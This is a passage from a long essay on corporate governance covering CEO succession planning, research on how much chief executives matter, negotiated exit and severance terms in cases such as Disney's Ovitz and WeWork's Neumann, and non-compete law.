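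In 2009 the SEC made it harder for companies to keep shareholder proposals about succession off the ballot, and more companies adopted succession plans. McConnell and Qi (2022), in *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?*, used this change to study share prices and found that disclosing a plan added value at some companies. This is evidence that plans can have a real effect, but a higher share price does not show that directors became more willing to dismiss a chief executive.

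Celentano and Mello's estimates suggest that a succession plan alone would not make a board much more willing to dismiss its chief executive. In their model, a plan cuts the real cost of replacing the chief executive by up to a third, or about 0.9% of assets. The directors' personal cost of dismissing stays the same, so the total cost they perceive falls by only about a tenth. Better information about the successor can even make a dismissal less likely, because directors wait for a stronger candidate.

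The dismissal example from the economic models similarly implies that a deputy whom the staff know and trust would help far more than a plan alone. In that example, the board could tolerate a 10% risk of an exodus. If a plan reduced the transition cost from 3 to 2, the board could tolerate 12.5%. If staff also trusted the successor enough to halve the damage from an exodus, it could tolerate 25%.

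Stronger boards probably explain much of the link between succession plans and timely dismissals. A better test would check whether boards that lost an heir apparent to illness or another employer became more reluctant to dismiss an underperforming chief executive.

### Leaders who resist an heir

Directors may avoid succession planning because the chief executive could take a request for a list of successors as a sign of distrust and become less cooperative. Celentano and Mello estimate that boards act as if adopting a plan costs 4% of the company's assets, even though profits did not fall noticeably after companies adopted one. They attribute the difference to the burden on directors themselves, chiefly extra unpaid work and friction with the chief executive. *Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the same research, reports that having many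 independent directors did not seem to improve planning.

A leader can block rivals without openly refusing to plan for succession, for instance by moving promising managers between jobs before they can build a record or by keeping them away from the board. Market Basket's directors asked to hear from other managers partly for this reason. Outsiders can rarely tell such tactics from ordinary management.

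More than two-thirds of the plans in the 2018 study also relied on the departing chief executive to take part in the transition. That is reasonable for a retirement, but a board that has just dismissed someone for dishonesty can hardly ask the same person to train the successor. A plan for dismissal has to work without the leader, so the directors must already know the candidates themselves.

Some objections to naming an heir are not self-serving. Hambrick and Lee (2025) argue in *A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* that planning is not always wise, because its drawbacks are easier to foresee than its results. A visible heir can weaken a good leader if managers start taking their disputes to the heir or delay projects that the next chief executive might cancel. Rivals may try to hire the heir, and managers whom the board passed over may leave.

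The steady profits after companies adopt plans are some evidence that planning does little harm. But published plans do not name anyone, so this evidence does not show what happens when everyone knows who is next. A board can reduce the risk by keeping the name to itself, or by giving several managers large divisions to run without publicly choosing among them. However, if the board keeps its choice secret and later dismisses the leader, staff have less reason to stay, because they have never thought of the successor as a future chief executive.

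## Measuring how much a chief executive matters

A ready successor makes a dismissal safer, but a board still has to judge how much worse the company would do without its current leader. Comparing companies' results before and after past changes of chief executive is an unreliable way to judge this, because boards often change leaders when something else has gone wrong, and that also affects the results.

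Luck alone can make a dismissal look successful. Suppose a company earns 7% a year on its assets under its chief executive, until bad luck cuts the return to 4%. The board dismisses the executive and hires someone equally able. When the bad luck ends, the return recovers to 7%, and the change of leader seems to have added 3 percentage points. A dismissal can also look like a mistake when the company's market is shrinking permanently, because even an excellent successor may have worse results than the predecessor.

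Ideally, researchers would assign leaders to organisations at random. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, did this in a laboratory, putting each manager in charge of several teams and allowing for differences in individual skill. Managers made a large difference to how well their teams did, and people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen at random. But laboratory teams are much simpler than companies. No board would choose its chief executive at random, so studies of real companies rely on deaths and illnesses, which boards do not choose, or follow executives who move between companies.

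### Share prices after sudden deaths

An event study of a sudden death begins with how the company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose they move 0.8% for every 1% that the market moves. On the day the company announces the death, the market falls 1% and the shares fall 4%. The market accounts for a fall of 0.8%, so the abnormal return, meaning the part the market does not account for, is

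−4% − (0.8 × −1%) = −3.2%.

If the market rises 0.5% the next day and the shares rise 1%, that day's abnormal return is +0.6%. The two-day total is −2.6%, or a $52 million loss for a company worth $2 billion.

This figure is informative only if the death surprised investors and no other important news came out at the same time. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, identified 520 top executives of listed American companies who had died, but kept only 149, mostly victims of heart attacks, accidents and strokes. They left out people with a known illness and deaths that coincided with news such as a merger. They also left out suicides, because the company's troubles might have contributed to them.

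*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) began this line of research. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026), one of the most thorough recent studies, covers only chief executives, while the two older studies include other senior executives.

| Study | Sudden deaths | Period | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
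| Johnson and colleagues | 53 | 1971–1982 | Close to zero |
| Nguyen and Nielsen | 149 | 1991–2008 | −1.2% over three days |
| Jenter and colleagues | 152 | 1980–2012 | −1.0% over four days |

None of these averages is reliably different from zero, although Jenter and colleagues find a clear fall of 1.7% on the day of the announcement. A small average could mean that chief executives hardly matter, or that large gains and losses cancel out.

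The spread of the price changes suggests that gains and losses cancel out. In the four days around the announcement, a tenth of the companies in Jenter and colleagues' sample lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%. Over an ordinary four days, the equivalent figures were about 6% in each direction. Johnson and colleagues had also found an unusually wide spread.

Nearly half of all shares beat the market over any three days, so a count of companies that did so needs to be compared with ordinary days. Nguyen and Nielsen report that 63 of their 149 companies, or 42%, had positive abnormal returns, and infer that those executives were paid more than they contributed. The count would look much the same if executives made no difference.

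Share prices also seem to react more strongly to a chief executive's unexpected death than they once did. *Shareholder perceptions of the changing impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) examined 240 such deaths between 1950 and 2009 and found that the price changes, whether up or down, grew markedly larger over the period. For an average company in the sample, worth $1.3 billion, the typical change grew by about $65 million, or 5% of the company's value, according to *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016). Quigley and colleagues think the most likely reason is that chief executives have become more important to results. However, the study measures shareholders' beliefs, and investors may simply pay more attention to leaders than they used to.

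### Deaths that raise the share price

Age accounts for some of the difference between gains and losses. In Jenter and colleagues' sample, a company's shares fell by 3.4% on average when a chief executive under 59 died suddenly, and rose by 4.4% when the executive was over 65. The gap was wider for founders, with an average fall of 5.9% for the younger group and an average rise of 7.0% for the older one.

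Among older chief executives, deaths raised the share price only if the person had been in the job for a long time. Entrenchment would produce this pattern. An older leader whom the board could easily remove is probably still there because the company benefits, but one who has become hard to remove may stay whether or not it does.

The best explanation for many of the share-price gains is that investors expected a better leader. Savings on pay are an unlikely explanation, because in the 48 cases with usable pay data, successors usually earned slightly more than the people they replaced, and the median change in annual pay was only 0.01% of the company's market value. Hopes of a takeover are also unlikely to explain the gains, because companies whose shares rose were not unusually likely to be sold.

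Companies' later results suggest that investors were often right. Two years after a sudden death, average profitability had hardly changed, but individual companies' profitability had risen or fallen more than at similar companies. It tended to fall where the share price had reacted worst and rise where it had reacted best. The three-year failure rate, measured relative to similar companies, was 14 percentage points higher in the third with the worst share-price reactions than in the third with the best, though this gap narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A falling share price can also harm a company directly, for instance by making it harder to raise money.

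A dismissed chief executive, unlike one who has died, can still rally staff or take relationships to a competitor, so a rise in the share price after a chief executive's death does not prove that the board should have dismissed them.

Illness gives a board more time to arrange a succession, which makes it a little more like a planned departure. Jenter and colleagues found 80 cases in which a company announced its chief executive's illness before he or she died or left. Shares fell by about 1% on average at the first announcement, though that could be chance, and rose by 2% when the company announced the departure. Investors seem to have wanted some ailing leaders to go sooner. But news of an illness often leaks out gradually. Apple did not disclose Steve Jobs's health problems for months despite widespread rumours, so no single day's price change could show how much investors thought he was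 worth.

### Chief executives in hospital

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and most companies have no listed shares. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) measured profits instead, matching the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies to hospital records from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company's profits in years when its chief executive was hospitalized with those in other years under the same chief executive.

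A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. This implies that profits fell from about 8.6% of assets to about 8.1%. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen worked, reported a loss of one percentage point for stays of ten days or more, a group that includes much longer illnesses. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

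Ten days in hospital usually means a far longer absence from work, which may help explain why such a short stay can do so much damage. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed an average of 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

Bennedsen and colleagues found similar losses for illnesses that doctors do not associate with stress, which suggests that poor results were not making executives ill. Losses were also similar for the deadliest diseases, which patients are unlikely to leave untreated until business is slow, so executives choosing quiet periods for operations probably does not explain the result either. Future hospital stays were also unrelated to current performance. The loss was only about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital, so the result is not just the effect of having any senior colleague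 away.

This is strong evidence that chief executives do something useful, but weak evidence that they are hard to replace. The ill leader had not been replaced, and during a short illness nobody may have had the authority that a permanent successor would have to make large decisions. The study also mostly covers small and medium-sized businesses, which have fewer managers to share the work.

An earlier Danish study, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), found that profitability declined when a chief executive died but not when another board member did. Becker and Hvide (2015), summarizing the study in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, put the decline at about one percentage point of assets over the four years around the death. These companies did have to find new leaders, and their profits still fell.

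### Founders who die or are replaced

Founders of young companies seem to be much harder to replace than the average chief executive. Becker and Hvide (2021), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 founders of Norwegian companies. Small start-ups often closed. Larger ones tended to survive, but their sales were about 60% lower on average than they would otherwise have been.

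Becker and Hvide's 2015 paper used a smaller sample of 205 founders who had held a majority of the shares before they died. It paired each company with a similar one, started in the same year, whose founder had lived. Becker and Hvide expected sales to dip and then recover, but saw no sign of recovery four or five years after the death. Bankruptcies doubled, which makes it unlikely that the heirs were simply closing sound businesses they did not want to run.

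Any sudden change of leader can disrupt a company, even if the successor is just as good. Becker and Hvide therefore compared the effects of founder chief executives' deaths with those of other chief executives' deaths. Losing a founder did much more damage. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* adds that the effect was weaker when the founder had provided money but did not work in the business. These results suggest that the founder's work mattered, beyond the disruption of changing leaders.

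But most of these companies were tiny. In the 2015 sample, any company with more than eight employees was in the largest fifth, and Becker and Hvide found no effect in that group, perhaps because those companies varied so much. A founder who does the selling, keeps the accounts and knows every customer is hard to replace, but that may change once the company can hire specialists.

Losing other early staff can also do a company lasting harm. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) compared about 25,000 American start-ups that had lost a member of their first-year team to an early death with similar companies that had not. Losing an ordinary employee from that team lowered revenue and employment by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. If the employee had joined in the second year, the company recovered within two or three years. Founders' deaths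 did more damage overall, especially to survival, but the first employees evidently also held knowledge that the company could not easily replace. A board that dismisses a founder may therefore harm the company more through the loss of early employees who follow the founder out than through the loss of the founder.

Investors also replace founders who are still alive. Becker and Hvide cite a study of 156 fast-growing companies that took venture capital and later listed on the stock market. Almost none changed their line of business, but they changed managers quite often. So a company can grow under new leaders while keeping its original idea. However, the study covers only companies that succeeded, so it leaves out any that failed after losing a founder. Investors also choose which founders to replace and when, so, as with any ordinary before-and-after comparison, what follows a replacement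 may not be caused by it.

### Executives who change companies

If an executive affects results, some of that effect should reappear at the next employer. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. After adjusting for lasting differences between the companies, they looked for patterns that moved with the person, such as an unusual number of acquisitions at both companies.

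"Managing with Style", a 2003 paper by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, used a statistical model to explain differences in companies' policies and performance. Adding the executives' identities to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. Individuals seemed to matter most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends and cost-cutting. Some executives were also consistently associated with higher profits, and those executives were better paid.

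But when an executive makes acquisitions at two companies, both boards may already have wanted them. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that a board may first decide to grow by acquisition and then hire someone known for it. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found that companies' policies changed no more than usual after departures that boards had not chosen. Policies changed unusually sharply only after departures that could have been the board's decision. They also found no sign that executives carried a style from one employer to the next.

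Jenter and colleagues object that Fee and colleagues studied only 109 deaths and combined sudden ones with those that followed a long illness. When they looked only at sudden deaths in their own study, they found unusually varied changes in profits, sales growth, dividends and cash afterward. Both studies found that average profits barely change when a chief executive dies.

Luck also makes it hard to work out what share of a company's results is due to its leader. Quigley and colleagues call this share the "CEO effect" and cite earlier research which found that it rose significantly between 1950 and 2009. But chance alone produces an apparent effect. If a company has four chief executives in 20 years and its profits each year are entirely random, some of the four will have better years than others, and on average who was in charge will appear to explain 3/19, or about 16%, of the variation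 in profits.

Bertrand and Schoar used a standard statistical adjustment that removes this error if each year's luck is independent of the last year's. But luck often persists, as when the head of an oil company serves through five years of high prices. The adjusted estimate of that executive's effect will still include part of the boom.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly found weaker effects. They then ran it again after randomly assigning executives to companies where those executives had never worked. These fictitious careers produced effects about as strong as the real ones. The approach is still in use. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2023) also tracks executives between companies and finds that they affect how closely a company's shares follow the market. But because random assignments produced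 similar effects, a four-point improvement in a model is poor evidence that executives matter. The studies of deaths and hospital stays are more convincing because they do not depend on this method.

### Valuable or irreplaceable

A valuable leader can still be easy to replace, like a pilot whose airline has ten others on standby, so the hospital study and the small average effect of sudden deaths are consistent. The hospital study measures what happens when the leader's work goes undone or falls to people with other jobs, while the change in share price after a sudden death reflects what investors expect from a permanent successor.

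Even that price change can overstate how indispensable the leader is, because the board may not appoint the best person available. Take again the company worth 100 under its leader and 97 under the best available replacement, a gap of 3. If investors expect the board to choose someone under whom the company would be worth 95, and expect the transition to cost 2, its value falls by 7 when the leader dies. The other 4 comes from a poor choice and a difficult handover, which better preparation could reduce.

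Pay can hide a leader's value in the same way. If a chief executive earns the company $10 million a year more than the next candidate would but is also paid $10 million more, shareholders lose nothing when that executive dies. Nguyen and Nielsen estimate that the average chief executive keeps about 65% of the extra value they create. If so, a 1% loss to shareholders would correspond to a loss of nearly 3% before counting the pay saved.

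The price change also reflects only the years the leader would otherwise have stayed, which Nguyen and Nielsen estimate at about five for the average executive in their sample. The death of a brilliant 70-year-old who was about to retire might therefore barely move the share price, while the death of an equally able 45-year-old founder could move it far more.

A short disruption and a lasting loss can cause the same fall in the share price. A company that earns 10 a year and is worth 100 loses 5 of that value if a chaotic transition halves its profits for one year. It also loses about 5 if profits under the successor are 5% lower every year from then on. A board can prepare for the disruption with cash and an interim leader, but it can avoid the lasting loss only by finding a better successor.

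All these figures are averages over fairly ordinary companies. The median company in Jenter and colleagues' full sample of deaths had assets of $92 million. Age, length of service, company size and everything else they measured together explained less than 35% of the variation in price changes, so a board could learn little about its own leader even from cases that matched closely on those measures. A person who built an unusual company may be an extreme case, or may have stayed too long, as the price rises after older founders' deaths suggest. Nvidia's fall of about 4% when it announced Huang's resignation would not have stood out among the price changes after these deaths, though few of the other companies were nearly as large.

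### What a board can measure before it acts

Directors can learn something about how much their chief executive matters from planned absences, such as a long holiday or a sabbatical. In the Danish study, absences did the most damage in fast-growing businesses, family firms and industries with highly educated staff, so boards of such companies have the most reason to examine these absences.

Profits vary too much for a single absence to show how much a chief executive matters. Suppose a company's profitability typically varies by 3 percentage points a year for unrelated reasons. To distinguish an effect of 0.5 points from chance with reasonable confidence, the board would need to reduce the standard error to about 0.25 points, which would take (3/0.25)², or 144, absences. Bennedsen and colleagues could detect the effect only because they had data on thousands of companies.

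Directors can learn more by observing how the company runs during a planned absence of its chief executive. Beforehand, they could list the decisions that will come up, name who will make each one, and agree that the chief executive will be out of reach. Afterwards, they could check which decisions waited, whether the largest customers were willing to deal with a deputy, and whether division heads settled their disputes without help. If 36 of 40 decisions went ahead on time, the other four would show where the company depends on one person. The board could then give another manager access to the relevant customers or information and repeat the test the following year.

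A chief executive who postpones difficult decisions until after a holiday will make the company look more self-sufficient than it is. One who wants to seem irreplaceable can withhold information so that work stalls, which shows the board that the company depends on the leader but not how able the leader is. A holiday of a few weeks is also a short test, and staff who willingly cover for a leader during it may still walk out if the board makes the absence permanent. Market Basket's 15 weeks without Demoulas in 2025 were a better test, partly because employees knew he might not come back.

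## Negotiated exits and partial loss of authority

A board that believes the company can manage without its chief executive may still prefer to pay for a quiet departure. A dismissed leader can sue, criticise the directors in the press, join a competitor or refuse to help the successor. In an exit agreement, the leader gives up some or all of these options in return for money and a more dignified exit. The board can also keep the leader but take away part of the job.

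### What the terms buy

An employment contract often sets part of the cost of a chief executive's exit in advance. The consultancy Meridian (2026) studied chief executives' contracts at 95 American companies and describes their main purpose as defining what a separation costs and what procedure it must follow.

Severance is the main payment, and it makes leaving more attractive than fighting. Paying it in instalments also gives the leader a reason to keep the other promises. Vesting lets the leader keep shares or options that would normally lapse on departure. This also costs the company money, but it gives the leader a stake in the successor's results. A leader who leaves with $50 million in shares loses $5 million if a public quarrel lowers the price by 10%.

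An advisory role lets the company keep drawing on the leader's knowledge, and often comes with the leader's promise not to compete. Procter & Gamble ousted its chief executive, Durk Jager, in 2000 after 18 months in the job, then paid him $9.5 million for future consulting and a non-compete agreement. The risk is that staff will keep taking their problems to the adviser.

An agreed announcement gives staff and investors one account of the departure, and a non-disparagement clause stops either side from contradicting it later. Employees may never learn why the leader left, though. A cooperation clause requires the leader to help with the handover and with any later lawsuits or investigations. In a release of claims, the leader gives up the right to sue, so the company knows the full cost of the departure. None of these terms binds the employees, who can still walk out.

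### How much boards pay

Yermack's *Golden Handshakes* (2004) examined 164 departures from Fortune 500 companies between 1996 and 2002. The 43 chief executives whom boards forced out received packages averaging $7.1 million, about twice as much as those who left voluntarily. The 2006 version, which covers 179 departures, found that boards awarded most severance at their own discretion rather than under a contract.

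Goldman and Huang found in *Contractual Versus Actual Severance Pay Following CEO Turnover* that about 40% of departing S&P 500 chief executives received more than their contracts required. The extra payment averaged $8 million, or about 2.4 times a year's pay. Among leaders forced out, it went mostly to those with the worst results, and more often at companies with heavy debts. Goldman and Huang think these leaders could do the most damage by prolonging a fight, and that indebted companies were least able to withstand one. Among leaders who left voluntarily, extra payments were associated with weaker boards.

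Share prices provide similar evidence. Yermack found that shares fell by 1.9% on average when companies disclosed a package for a leader who had left voluntarily. For dismissed leaders, the fall was only 0.2%, which could be chance. Shareholders apparently see some value in paying a dismissed leader to go quietly, though nobody can observe the fights these payments prevented.

### Severance promised in advance

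Economists have also asked whether promising severance makes a leader easier to remove later. In *CEO Replacement under Private Information*, Inderst and Müller (2009) model a chief executive who learns before the board does whether he or she is still right for the company, and who can keep the job by hiding bad news.

Suppose a leader who suits the company expects to earn $12 million by staying, and one who doesn't expects $6 million. If severance is $5 million, both stay, but at $7 million the unsuitable one leaves. However, a leader can now neglect the job and still collect $7 million, so the company must also pay more for good results, which makes staying more attractive. Because of this extra expense, the company in the model does not offer enough severance to remove every leader it would be better off without. A cap on severance would leave even more of them in place.

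Inderst and Müller distinguish severance promised in advance from a top-up offered at departure. The board gains by offering a top-up once the leader's work is done, but a leader who expects one will work less hard beforehand. The company would do better if it could commit to not offering one. Goldman and Huang's figures suggest that many boards make no such commitment.

Almazan and Suarez (2003), in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures*, argue that some entrenchment combined with generous severance can be desirable. In Yermack's summary of their model, severance stops a strong board from replacing leaders too readily, which encourages leaders to make long-term investments. Under a weak board, it gives the leader a reason to leave. Yermack doubts that this explains much actual severance, because a payment that the board decides on only when the leader departs cannot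 have reassured the leader earlier.

Critics call such payouts a reward for failure. A leader who knows that dismissal pays well has less to fear from it. At Procter & Gamble's next annual meeting, shareholders heard a resolution that called Jager's package "obscene". Peggy Huang, Goldman's co-author, found that companies with severance agreements later had worse share returns than the market, even after she allowed for size, risk and governance. Companies that promised only cash had the worst returns, according to Tulane University's *Researcher says CEO severance provisions impair stock performance* (2011).

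This is some evidence for the critics, but companies with poor prospects may have to promise severance to attract a good chief executive. The finding about cash is more useful to a board, since it suggests paying at least partly in shares. The critics' case is stronger against severance promised at hiring than against a payment to end a dispute. By the time there is a dispute, the failure has already happened, and the board has to compare the payment with the likely damage from a fight.

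### Disney and Michael Ovitz

Disney paid about $130 million to part with its president, Michael Ovitz, after 14 months. Ovitz had been one of Hollywood's most powerful agents, earning at least $20 million a year from his agency, and would not give that up without protection in case the new job went wrong. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), dismissal for anything short of gross negligence or malfeasance would entitle him under his five-year contract to the rest of his salary, $7.5 million a year for missed bonuses, three million share options at once and $10 million in place of a second set of options. If he simply quit, he would lose all of this, and Disney could stop him from working for a competitor.

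The contract gave Ovitz a strong reason to wait for Disney to fire him. In September 1996, less than a year after Ovitz started, general counsel Sanford Litvack told him to look for a graceful exit, and Ovitz refused. Chief executive Michael Eisner hoped that Sony would hire him, which would have spared Disney the severance payment. When those talks failed, Ovitz told Eisner that he would chain himself to his desk. Money may not have been his main motive for staying, since in late November he still hoped he could repair matters if he lasted until Christmas.

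Litvack looked for grounds to dismiss Ovitz for cause and found none. He also refused to use the threat of such a dismissal to negotiate a lower payment. Ovitz's lawyers would have called the bluff, and Disney could have faced a lawsuit and a reputation for breaking its contracts.

In December Eisner turned down Ovitz's requests for further concessions. The two men agreed on a press release and promised not to disparage each other. Ovitz received about $38 million in cash, and the options made up most of the rest. Shareholders sued, but after a 37-day trial and an appeal the courts cleared the directors.

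Disney therefore paid Ovitz almost nothing beyond what his contract required. The cost came from agreeing to that contract, which had looked better in 1995, when news of his hiring raised Disney's market value by more than $1 billion in a day.

### WeWork and Adam Neumann

Adam Neumann, co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had a controlling vote, so his exit was more expensive. He stepped down as chief executive in September 2019 after a planned stock market listing collapsed. A month later WeWork had nearly run out of money, and its largest investor, SoftBank, agreed to a rescue that included terms for Neumann. Fortune (2019) reported that employees were angry about his payout, which became public while managers were considering thousands of layoffs.

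SoftBank later backed out of buying the shares. Ali (2020) reported in *Adam Neumann Has Not Received His Total Exit Package Fee* that Neumann had received only part of his fee by October 2020. In February 2021, days before a trial, SoftBank announced a confidential settlement with him and a special committee of WeWork's board (SoftBank, 2021). The terms soon leaked, mostly through *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) and *Adam Neumann’s WeWork golden parachute even bigger than previously reported* (The Real Deal, 2021).

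| | Promised in October 2019 | Reported after the 2021 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares to SoftBank | Almost $1 billion | $480 million at first, $578 million in a later count |
| Fee for consulting and not competing | About $185 million | Part already paid, plus $50 million |
| Credit | $500 million credit line | Five more years to repay about $430 million |
| Legal costs | None reported | $50 million |
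| Other shares | Better terms on a special class of shares | About $245 million, if WeWork met certain conditions |

The total that Neumann received is uncertain. Fortune (2024) counted $578 million for shares, $185 million for a non-compete agreement and a $106 million settlement payment, which add up to $869 million. This sum could be too high, because the settlement payment probably includes the last $50 million of the non-compete fee, and Neumann may never have received the whole $185 million. Most of the money was for shares he owned, so not all of it was severance.

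In return, SoftBank got control of WeWork without a long fight against a founder who could outvote the other shareholders. Neumann also stayed out of the business for four years under a non-compete clause. After the clause expired in October 2023, he offered about $650 million for WeWork, which was by then bankrupt, according to a second Fortune (2024) report.

In both Neumann's dispute with SoftBank and Benchmark's with Travis Kalanick at Uber, one side gave up its leverage first and ended up in court. Neumann gave up his job before SoftBank had paid. At Uber the investor gave way first, when Benchmark dropped its threats before Kalanick had signed what he promised.

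### Taking away part of the job

A board that does not want to lose its leader can reduce the leader's powers instead. A chief executive who gives up the chair no longer runs board meetings or sets their agenda. A spending limit makes it harder for the leader to commit the company to investments that suit only the present manager, as Shleifer and Vishny described, though a determined leader can split a large project into several small ones. Insisting on a strong deputy gives the directors a second source of information and perhaps a successor. A special committee can oversee an investigation without the leader present, as one did at OpenAI after Sam Altman returned.

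A suspended leader can no longer give orders, but the board can still reverse the suspension. Market Basket's directors suspended Arthur T. Demoulas before they dismissed him. Apple instead took away Steve Jobs's division and left him as chairman, which gave him time to plan a new company.

Reducing a leader's powers can also cause the failure the board fears. Before Ovitz started at Disney, Litvack and the chief financial officer refused to report to him, and Eisner let them. Ovitz later said Eisner's close supervision had kept him from making the changes he wanted. The court did not need to decide whether he was right. Directors who restrict a leader and then see poor results likewise can't be sure whether the restrictions caused them.

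### Tesla's 2018 settlement

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, lost the chair in 2018 because of the SEC, the American market regulator, rather than his own board. That August he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud on 27 September and asked the court to bar him from running any listed company. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day.

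The SEC settled with Musk two days after suing him. He agreed to give up the chair for at least three years but remained chief executive. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla promised to add two independent directors and oversee his public statements about the company. Tesla's shares rose about 17% on the next trading day. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman, said that punishing an executive can hurt innocent investors when a company depends on that person's skills. Musk's apparent indispensability seems to have influenced even a regulator with no stake in Tesla.

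The settlement probably changed Musk's formal authority more than his real authority. He still ran the company and owned about a fifth of its shares. Robyn Denholm, who became chair, had been a director since 2014. One of the two new directors was Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who had recently called Musk a close friend. In February 2019 the SEC complained to the court that Musk had tweeted about Tesla's production without approval. The two sides then agreed on a more detailed list of topics he had to clear with a lawyer.

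In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk had controlled Tesla when it negotiated his pay in early 2018, citing, among other things, his shareholding, his ties to directors, his importance to the company and his titles. The settlement took away one of those titles but left his other sources of control largely unchanged. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the pay because it thought that cancelling it was the wrong remedy.

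Even so, a separate chair can call the directors together and set an agenda that the chief executive dislikes. That power would matter a great deal if Tesla's directors ever wanted to remove Musk, but they showed little sign of this in the years after the settlement.

### Research on separating the two posts

Goyal and Park (2002), in *Board Leadership Structure and CEO Turnover*, found that boards were less likely to replace a chief executive for poor results when the same person was also chair. This fits the idea that chairing the board helps a leader resist dismissal, but boards that already trust or fear their leader may also be more likely to give that person both posts.

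Separating the posts of chair and chief executive does not reliably improve results. Dey, Engel and Liu (2011), in *CEO and Board Chair Roles*, found that companies which split the posts under pressure from investors had lower share returns on the announcement and performed worse afterwards. Krause and Semadeni (2013), in *Apprentice, Departure, and Demotion*, found that separation helped companies after poor results and harmed them after good ones. The effect was strongest when the chief executive lost the chair but stayed in the job, as Musk did. Splitting the posts therefore makes more sense as a response to a particular problem than as a rule for every company.

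It also matters which post the leader keeps. In Yermack's sample, 11 of the 43 chief executives forced out by their boards briefly became chair, which may ease the handover but lets them watch the successor closely. Yermack excluded another 16 leaders, mostly founders, who gave up the chief executive title but stayed on as highly paid officers, usually as chair. Some of them later took the job back because they were dissatisfied with their successors.

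### Gradual or abrupt removal

Gradual removal works best when the leader's main source of power is knowledge or relationships, because a successor needs time to take these over. It also lets staff and customers see the company working under other people before they decide whether to leave. It is safer if the leader lacks the votes to replace the directors and has a reason to cooperate, such as unvested shares.

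Delay is dangerous when the leader can use their remaining powers to undo the decision. A chief executive who still controls appointments can move loyal managers into important posts, and one who controls the bank accounts or company seal can make the dismissal hard to enforce. A board also has reason to act at once if misconduct is continuing, since delay allows more harm or gives the leader time to destroy evidence.

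In the dismissal example from the economic models, small changes in the risk of a staff exodus can determine whether a gradual removal is better than an abrupt one. The board gains 4 if staff accept the dismissal, and an exodus would reduce that payoff by 40. If an abrupt dismissal carries a 15% risk of an exodus, the board should expect to lose 2. Suppose that removing the leader over six months reduces the payoff by 1 but lowers the risk to 5%, because staff get used to the successor. The board can then expect to gain 1. But if the leader spends those months organising and the risk rises to 20%, the board should expect to lose 5.

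Directors who favour secrecy and speed can reply that they rarely know how a leader will use advance warning. After learning that he would lose his division, Jobs tried to oust John Sculley. Ovitz knew for almost three months that Eisner wanted him out and did no obvious harm, but he had few allies inside Disney and stood to collect a fortune if he caused no trouble.

Keeping a planned dismissal secret can also leave directors without support, as OpenAI's board found when Mira Murati would not defend its decision to remove Sam Altman. Secrecy is easiest to justify while the leader could still block the vote.

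A board can also act quickly without making a final decision. It can prepare in private, suspend the leader with pay, cut off access to accounts and systems the same day, and then take several weeks to investigate and negotiate the exit. This prevents the leader from using the powers of the office while the successor settles in. But employees have more reason to protest while the decision is still open than after a final dismissal, so a suspension is risky if the leader can rally them from outside.

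## Where a dismissed leader can go, and who follows

A leader's promise not to compete is worth paying for only if the leader has somewhere else to go. An outside option is the best alternative a person or group has if they leave. It can also change the terms of a job long before anyone resigns.

Suppose a leader and a close team bring in $50 million a year for their company, which pays them $15 million. A replacement team on the same pay would bring in $30 million. If a rival offers the present team $25 million, matching the offer would cost the company an extra $10 million, while losing the team would cost it $20 million in earnings. The company does better to match the offer, so the team stays and gets a raise. But if half the team could not legally work for the rival for a year, the rival might offer only $12 million, and the company could ignore the threat.

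### What the law allows

*Section 16600* of California's Business and Professions Code (2024) voids contracts that stop someone from working in a lawful profession or business, with few exceptions, including one for people who sell a business. Another section, which the law firm Snell & Wilmer quotes, extends the ban to contracts signed in other states. Workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce a void contract.

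Rules in other states vary widely, according to *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (El-Aswad, 2026). Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban non-competes completely. Wyoming's ban has an exception for executives and managers. Washington's ban takes effect on 30 June 2027 and will void existing agreements as well as new ones, according to Akin Gump's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements* (2026). Several states protect only workers who earn less than a set amount, about $119,500 a year in Oregon, which leaves chief executives and senior engineers bound. In 2025, Florida made non-competes easier to enforce against high earners.

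The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in April 2024, when it estimated that they bound about one in five American workers. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), the FTC's chairman called the rule plainly illegal and promised to sue over individual abusive agreements instead. A bill in Congress would ban most non-competes but exempt senior executives who have severance agreements, so boards could still use non-competes in many of the departures where they matter most.

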